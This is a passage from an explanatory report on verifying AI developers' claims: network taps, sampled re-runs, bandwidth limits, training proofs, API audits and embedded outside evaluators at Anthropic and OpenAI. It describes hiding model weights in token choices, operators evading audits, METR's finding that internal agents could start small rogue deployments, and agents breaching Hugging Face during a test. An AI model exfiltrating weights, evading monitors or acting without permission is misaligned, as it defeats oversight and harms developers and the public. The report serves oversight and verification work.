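The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building, but the paper acknowledges that the work itself could still take place. A tap at the entrance would also miss an internal model whose users and experiments were all inside the building. Cankaya's broader design would catch more of this use, because it puts taps around groups of a few hundred chips.

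The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so a re-run has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use them to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. With 200,000 busy GPUs, an operator could send out about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Operators could nearly close this leak by making their calculations exactly repeatable. The device would not limit hidden messages going in, and other security measures would have to deal with radio signals and power cables.

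### How far 300 challenges go

Random challenges follow the same arithmetic as Shavit's chip inspections. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of records false and 300 challenges, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Challenges | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
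|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so three hundred challenges are as informative for a billion records as for a million. The amount of checking therefore need not grow with the data centre.

However, the formula counts records, not computation. Suppose a company answers a billion requests in a day and a forbidden job leaves only 1,000 records. That is one record in a million, so 300 challenges would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the job, even if it used a tenth of the chips. The verifier could instead make a record more likely to be picked the more computation the operator says it represents. It would then have to watch for jobs whose size the operator had understated, which the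 re-runs would help to reveal.

Issuing more challenges won't reveal work that left no record, because challenges are picked from the records. In the earlier example of an operator that declares 9,000 of its 10,000 chips, every record from the 9,000 could pass while the other 1,000 ran on a network with no tap. A chip behind a tap could also do undeclared work and send nothing out. The only defence against untapped chips is a reliable count of chips and cables.

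Re-running the declared work of chips behind a tap shows how busy those chips should have been, which helps with compute accounting. The verifier could also fill a machine's spare memory with random data and then demand pieces of it at short notice. A machine that answered quickly enough would have no room for a second model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, so the check would be occasional. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can use response time to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's, which the check may need to do.

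### Links too slow for training

Taps work better for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve a large model by themselves, and the text going in and out is easy to record. For a large training run, the verifier would have to put the whole cluster behind taps or install much faster taps between the chips.

A verifier could instead insist on links that are too slow for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. In an ordinary large training run, each group trains a copy of the model on different data, and the groups combine their changes to every weight after each step. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, each group would send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. During inference, each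 group would need to exchange only text.

| Use of a 128-chip group | Data in each direction, per second |
|---|---|
| Text for inference | 85 kilobytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) |
| Training with reduced communication | 13.1 megabytes |
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |

The limit would not harm inference, but it would slow even the reduced-communication training about a hundredfold. Loading a model would also take much longer, about 75 days for Llama, so the proposal includes a physical switch that allows fast transfers periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch.

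This method is particularly useful in a closed stack because inspectors would check cables and switches without seeing any code, and it would hardly matter who had designed the chips. Inspectors would still have to rule out hidden connections, for example by enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The figures in the 2024 proposal are meant as illustrations, and developers would have to say how much bandwidth their systems need, which would be higher for models that produce images or video.

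The safety margin depends on how much communication training requires, and newer methods require less. In one such method, DiLoCo, each group trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of roughly the number of steps between them, though the combined model can perform worse. The bandwidth proposal allowed for this by assuming 100 times fewer exchanges, each compressed to a hundredth of its size.

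Small experiments had already gone further. In one, a model with 150 million weights trained for 500 steps between data exchanges with little loss of quality, and in another, researchers compressed the exchanged data 117-fold during fine-tuning. If both results held at once for a model like Llama, training would need about 2.2 megabytes per second, and the limit would slow it only about eighteenfold. To fit under the limit at full speed, developers would have to cut communication about a millionfold, which seems a long way off. But research continues, including at Google, where a team wrote *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

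A change in how developers train models could weaken the proposal more than better compression could. If a model spends most of its training generating text that it later learns from, most of the computation is inference, which slow links would not prevent. A verifier using this method would need to revise the limit regularly and also check what the groups were producing.

### Proving how a model was trained

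A proof-of-learning is a training transcript like the ones that Shavit's inspections require. The verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the training steps up to the next saved copy and checks whether the results match. Repeating one segment in a thousand takes roughly a thousandth of the original run's computation. A proof-of-training-data is meant to show that a model learned from a stated dataset and from no other significant data. For both, the verifier needs suitable chips and either access to private data or a sealed facility that can examine it.

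Neither recording network traffic nor re-running sampled work gives a verifier a finished tool. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in 2026 that there was still no technical method for checking developers' claims about their training runs.

Their preferred solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Such proofs already work for inference on medium-sized models. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip could normally process those tokens in about half a second.

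Random sampling means this takes less computing than it might seem. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, in a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as much work to prove if zkLLM's measured trend continued, but nobody knows whether it would.

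Training is much harder to prove. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the VeriLoRA system needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model, and a leading training run involves millions of full steps on a far larger model. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a run would take around 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself.

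Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the overhead during training to between 2 and 10 per cent. The operator would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training, and would later prove only the parts that an auditor picked at random. They expect a proof of concept that a developer could deploy in about three years. Most of their figures are estimates. The main one they measured is the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable, which was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a small model on eight Nvidia H100s.

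They list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the step in which a model works out how to change its weights, which they say nobody has proved for even a million weights. They presumably mean in the arithmetic that chips actually perform, since VeriLoRA, which seems to contradict the claim, uses a simplified form. Their design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, models that use only some of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. They call the last two increasingly important for leading models, so a verifier that could prove only the initial training would miss much of the work.

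Their system would still need network taps. Without an outside record, every fingerprint would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place.

### When the operator supplies the checking machine

To re-run work done on a custom chip, the verifier may have to get the chip from the operator, as it may when calibrating a power sensor for such a chip. The verifier may also lack the compiler, which translates a model into the chip's instructions and helps determine the order in which the chip adds numbers. A different order can change the rounding, so the results may not match exactly. Statistical tests such as DiFR tolerate small differences, but an exact match is stronger evidence.

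If the operator provides the chip and the compiler, it also provides the fast machine that checks its claims. Cankaya proposes withholding the recorded output from that machine so that it can't copy the answer. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts sends the machine only the recorded request and the weights, then compares the result with the recorded output itself.

Blinding protects less well if the operator designed both the original chip and the one used for checking. A hidden fault in the design could make both chips produce the same wrong result, so their outputs would match. To look for such a fault, the verifier could mix in test jobs whose answers it had already computed on ordinary processors.

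| Remedy | What the verifier needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded re-run on the operator's type of chip | The chip, its compiler and a small trusted computer | A proposal, with a prototype of a related device |
| Software that imitates the chip's arithmetic | An exact description of the chip's rounding and order of operations | Cankaya's proof of concept on a model with 4 billion weights |
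| A fixed order of operations on every chip | An operator willing to run the original work that way | Identical results on several Nvidia GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise rulebook for the chip's arithmetic | Inference on a 13-billion-weight model, in simplified arithmetic |

TrustGuard, the related device in the first row, holds back an untrusted processor's output until a small checker has repeated its arithmetic. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the checker, but not for an AI accelerator.

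Imitating the chip in software looks most useful for a custom chip, because the verifier can run the software on processors from a supplier it trusts, but it would be slow. If an ordinary server performs 10¹² operations per second and the imitation needs 100 times as many operations as the original, repeating one 2,048-token request on a 13-billion-weight model would take about an hour and a half. Twenty servers could check 300 such requests in just under a day, but a model a hundred times larger would need 2,000 servers or a much longer wait.

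The operator would also have to document how its chip does arithmetic. The verifier could test the documents by running random calculations on the chip and checking whether a software model based on the documents gave exactly the same results. This would let an honest operator show that its description was accurate, but it might object that the details would help competitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites software models of Nvidia's hardware, so someone would have to do the same work for TPUs and Trainium.

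Outside customers could make this easier. Anthropic leases TPU equipment through Broadcom, and a regulator might borrow some of those machines instead of asking Google for samples. Google would then not have picked the chips for the inspection, though they would need to be the same generation as the ones it used for its own models. The regulator would probably still need Google's compiler. It also could not borrow a chip this way if the operator had never supplied it to anyone else.

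## Checking which model is answering

Power sensors, network taps and inspections all need the operator's cooperation, but anyone with an account can query a public AI service. A company may publish a safety report on a model, describe the safeguards around it, and state that this model is the one serving its customers. How much of that statement an outsider can confirm depends mainly on whether they have the model's weights.

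An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate what the model should have answered. Without the weights, the auditor can only compare the service with its past behaviour, or with another service that is said to run the same model.

### Why one model gives different answers

The obvious test is to run the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. These often differ even when the model is the same, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

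The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Different orders give slightly different results, which occasionally change which token the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same request, sent 1,000 times, on a setting that should always pick the most likely token.

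### How DiFR allows for rounding

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score. The sampling software typically adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A verifier with the weights, the seed and the sampling procedure can therefore recalculate the totals and measure how far the operator's choice was from its own:

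gap = highest total − total for the operator's token

Suppose the operator's answer contains the word "large", and the verifier calculates a total of 8.30 for "large" and 8.31 for "big". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If the total for "large" were 5.00, the gap would be 3.31, and a different model or setting would be a more likely explanation.

The verifier feeds the whole finished answer through the model at once, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. It caps the largest gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

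Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens from each of nine configurations per model. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. One dishonest configuration compressed the model's weights to four bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. DiFR detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, or a few pages of text.

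The smallest changes were hard to detect in the 30-billion-parameter model when the threshold had to allow for several kinds of hardware. One legitimate software package differed from the others about as much as a mild form of compression did, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. A verifier has to decide in advance which differences to accept.

DiFR also needs the operator to disclose the seed and sampling procedure, except for requests at "temperature zero", a setting that removes the random numbers. Anyone with the weights can check answers to these requests today, but a dishonest operator could run the correct model for them and a cheaper one for all other requests. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

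A developer that keeps its weights secret won't give them to an outside auditor. It could still run DiFR to find its own faults, or let a verifier run DiFR inside a sealed facility like the one Cankaya proposes.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

The same calculation can limit theft by an attacker who controls a company's servers and hides a model's weights in the wording of its answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose that the company log every request, answer and seed. A separate server would then recheck a random sample and flag tokens that the model was unlikely to have picked.

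To avoid detection, the attacker could hide information only where rounding leaves more than one plausible token. In a simplified calculation, Rinberg and colleagues assume that this happens at 2 per cent of positions, with two options at each. A choice between two tokens carries one bit, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could hide about 20 bits.

In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the detector limited hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the data sent out, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That would slow a leak at least 200-fold, so a two-day leak would take more than a year. By then the company might have found the attacker, or the stolen model might be out of date.

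The limit holds only if the logs are complete, the checking server reports its results accurately, the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and the weights can't leave by another route, such as a stolen disk. A company can try to meet these conditions to stop a thief. But in a closed stack, the company controls the logs, the checking server and the random selection, so a verifier who suspects the company itself would need independent control of all three. Network taps could provide part of that control by protecting the logs.

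### Audits without the operator's help

An auditor may have the weights of an open model but no seed and no cooperation from the company serving it. The company might secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Honest companies also serve the same model in different ways, for example by choosing different temperatures or adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see.

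*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a substitute model from a changed setting by measuring how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. A changed setting makes the whole batch of answers more or less likely, so the method first corrects for that shift. If the model has been substituted, some answers are still very unlikely after the correction. The method flags a service when the number of these answers in a sample of 200 exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the test.

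The researchers collected 143,955 answers from commercial services. For the 26 services they classed as honest and ordinary, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent. They then simulated dishonest services by replacing about 10 per cent of the claimed model's answers with another model's. With 200 requests, the method detected at least 69 per cent of these services in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

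Two of the failures matter for a company that serves its own models, because a developer that wanted to save money would probably substitute one of its own older or smaller models rather than a competitor's. The method almost never detected the claimed model's previous version when it came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers. Even when a quarter of the answers came from the old version, the method detected it only 7 per cent of the time.

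The other service that failed the test openly added its own system prompt. The method flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. Developers often put safety instructions in a system prompt, so a similar test might flag a company for adding a safeguard.

When only the developer has the weights, an auditor can record a fingerprint of the model's answers and compare other services' answers with it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested this on 16 models, including several from the Claude family. It ran 1,000 audits for each of the 240 ways to substitute one model for another, and clearly distinguished every substitution from honest service. These were complete substitutions, which are easier to detect than partial ones.

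Such tests work well against resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that drew on more than 54 suppliers, some labelled as having undisclosed origins. An auditor can take a fingerprint from the developer's official service and compare the reseller's answers with it. When the developer is the company under suspicion, its official service can't also be the trusted reference.

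### Watching for changes

The auditor can still check whether a service stays the same. Some services return each token with the probabilities of the leading candidates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and tracked the average probabilities. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

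In an initial test on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 91.5 per cent of the time. More than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) then revealed 37 suspected changes, one of them at xAI and none at OpenAI.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two did not reply. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach.

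A later method needs only the text of the answers. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but some can produce either of two words because the model gives them almost equal probability. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs. Even a slight change to the model can make one of the two words stop appearing.

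In the laboratory, this method scored 90 per cent on the same kind of comparison, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The researchers then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, up to 78 per cent had at least one border input. That survey excluded expensive endpoints, and so probably most of the leading closed models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this hid the first word too.

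### January and March

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in January and finds that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. In March, the auditor wants to know whether the same model is still answering.

1. In January, the auditor finds five border inputs and sends each one 50 times. One of them might produce "The" 26 times and "A" 24 times.
2. In March, the auditor sends each input three more times with the same settings.
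3. The auditor checks whether the answers to each input still vary.

If nothing has changed and both words are equally likely, all three answers to one input will agree a quarter of the time. The chance that they agree for all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who sees this in March has strong evidence of a change. But if the auditor ran the check daily for 60 days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 6 per cent. Chauvin and colleagues reduced false alarms by counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

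A changed pattern proves only that something between the request and the answer has changed, which could be the model, the system prompt, a filter or the hardware. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several recent audit methods because they compare a service with a single reference configuration, so an honest company that changes its settings appears to have substituted the model.

Infrastructure faults can also change a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that, at their peak, degraded 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The bugs went undetected for weeks, so a company may be unable to explain a change that an outsider has noticed.

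An unchanged fingerprint may be falsely reassuring. A filter that blocks only dangerous requests would probably not affect five harmless prompts, so the company could remove it without changing the fingerprint.

| What the company changed | Likely effect on the fingerprint | Does January's safety result still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Changes | Not without a new test |
| The system prompt | Probably changes | Uncertain |
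| A filter for dangerous requests | Probably none | Not for those requests |
| Chips or serving software | May change | Probably |

The auditor should therefore repeat at least part of the safety test in March, whatever the fingerprint shows. The fingerprint is still useful because it is easy enough to check every day and can show when a full test is needed sooner.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the public model in January was the one described in the company's safety report. An auditor with access to the model before its release could take a fingerprint then and compare it with one taken from the public service at launch. The company would have to use the same settings for both, or explain the differences.

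A regulator could make these checks more informative by requiring companies to log the date and nature of every change to a public model. If an auditor then detected a change that wasn't in the log, the regulator could ask the company about that specific change. The answer would still be the company's own account, but the regulator could compare it with the date and size of the change the auditor measured.

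### Recognised testers and models out of reach

All these tests assume that the auditor receives the same service as everyone else. A company might recognise a tester by the account or by unusual prompts, such as the letter "x" sent every hour. It could then give the tester the approved model and its customers a different one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research showing that providers can evade audits in this way, or by substituting another model only some of the time.

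Auditors are harder to recognise if they use many ordinary accounts and ask realistic questions. Mei and colleagues drew part of their test set from real conversations. Customers could also contribute some of their own exchanges, which the company would have had no reason to treat as tests. Chauvin and colleagues argue that giving testers special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a company that depends on its customers' trust.

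The company also decides what the interface reveals. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through the reseller OpenRouter. This blocked one-token tests there, though OpenAI may have had an unrelated reason, and its own interface still allowed such tests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of commercial services typically can't control how the model picks its words or see the company's internal logs.

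Outsiders cannot run these tests on a model that only the company's staff use, because it has no public interface. An evaluator working inside the company could send it the same prompts, but only if they knew the model existed.

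## Outside evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. What they can check depends on the terms they negotiate with each company, including which systems they can see, which employees they can question and what they can publish.

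### From black box to white box

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they have. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. They may also see the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering, or test a version without safety filters. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. White-box access covers all the internal values and lets evaluators retrain the model.

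| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues proposed these levels partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They also found that the time evaluators get varies widely. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days.

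Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. But they might work out parts of the model's design from its token probabilities, or carry know-how from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

The levels describe tests of a single model. An embedded evaluator may also study how a company uses and monitors its internal models, and incident records can be more useful for this than weights. An evaluator with incident records and only black-box access to the models could therefore know more about the company's conduct than a tester who had only the weights.

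### METR's exercise at four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

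Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report using the information it was allowed to disclose.

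METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop over the following months.

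METR published the report in May. The Hugging Face breach in July fits METR's view that agents could act on a small scale without permission, though the agents in the breach were taking part in a hacking test that OpenAI had started.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these decisions.

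The report is weaker evidence about the industry because companies could withdraw silently. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. The report could be accurate about the four that stayed and still give too favourable a picture of AI companies in general.

### A staff survey and a missing answer

METR has also reviewed companies' safety claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

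Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, wording and broad answer options, and its own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

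A small survey can leave a lot of uncertainty even when everyone gives the same answer. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and all 20 say no. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, up to 14 per cent of the whole staff might still say yes.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, it had gained further evidence from its own tests and from the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report.

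Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review that anticipated the changes. METR kept its original review available so readers can see what it had criticised. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to indicate where it had relied on non-public evidence. Some of that evidence came from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

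A reader with only Anthropic's summary could have questioned the reasoning but probably wouldn't have noticed the miscounted answer. Access to the underlying material is especially useful for finding such mistakes, because the company has no reason to hide evidence of an error it doesn't know about.

### The autumn 2026 agreements

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would instead examine the information and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they could share.

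Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

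OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a research lab that analyses their inner workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give terms for two of the agreements. thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's terms for the others.

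| Agreement | Staff | Length | Subject | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six | — | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | None | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Anthropic and Faculty | — | — | Tests of models, including whether they behave as intended | More limited than METR's; details unsettled in October | — | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports |
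| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six | Four months | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | — | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | — | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
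| OpenAI and Transluce | A team that OpenAI must approve | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Possible redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

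METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the broadest subject. At OpenAI, each assessor works on a narrower question. METR's second assessment there, which concerns the company's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Accounts of METR's access at Anthropic differ on whether some information is withheld from METR or only from its publications. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are "off limits". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the same three categories as material Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR can take a model's architecture into account in its conclusions without publishing it, but if METR can't read about the architecture at all, it may miss risks that depend on it.

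Transluce's agreement lets it study at least one internal-only model but not publish results about that model. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee might act on a problem with an internal model.

Evaluators can depend on a company for more than payment. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its work, though AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence, but its work for OpenAI resembles a consultant's more than an inspector's.

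### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

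The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect trade secrets without limiting what evaluators could publish. Having employees watch could also protect secrets, but might discourage other employees from speaking openly.

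Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

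More than 200 researchers had signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September called for independent evaluation but did not explain how to carry it out.

Even a report that the company can't veto may contain little evidence. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

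Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Readers who can't examine it have to rely on METR's judgement. That is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, because METR has no product to sell, but a government that distrusts METR has little reason to accept the result.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In October it had promised METR to require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, so either this assessment had different terms or the categories are broader than the promise implied.

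### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' scopes were narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

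Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' statements support much of the article's criticism. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

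thezvi makes a further objection, that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A regulator would probably care more about that than about many of the technical questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on their task, assessors could receive resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

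The assessors are getting far more access than a public user gets, so OpenAI can fairly call it deep. But an employee who needs information from another team can usually search for it or ask a colleague, while these assessors must ask the company to widen their access. The critics are therefore right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI declined in the first one.

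### Employees as a source

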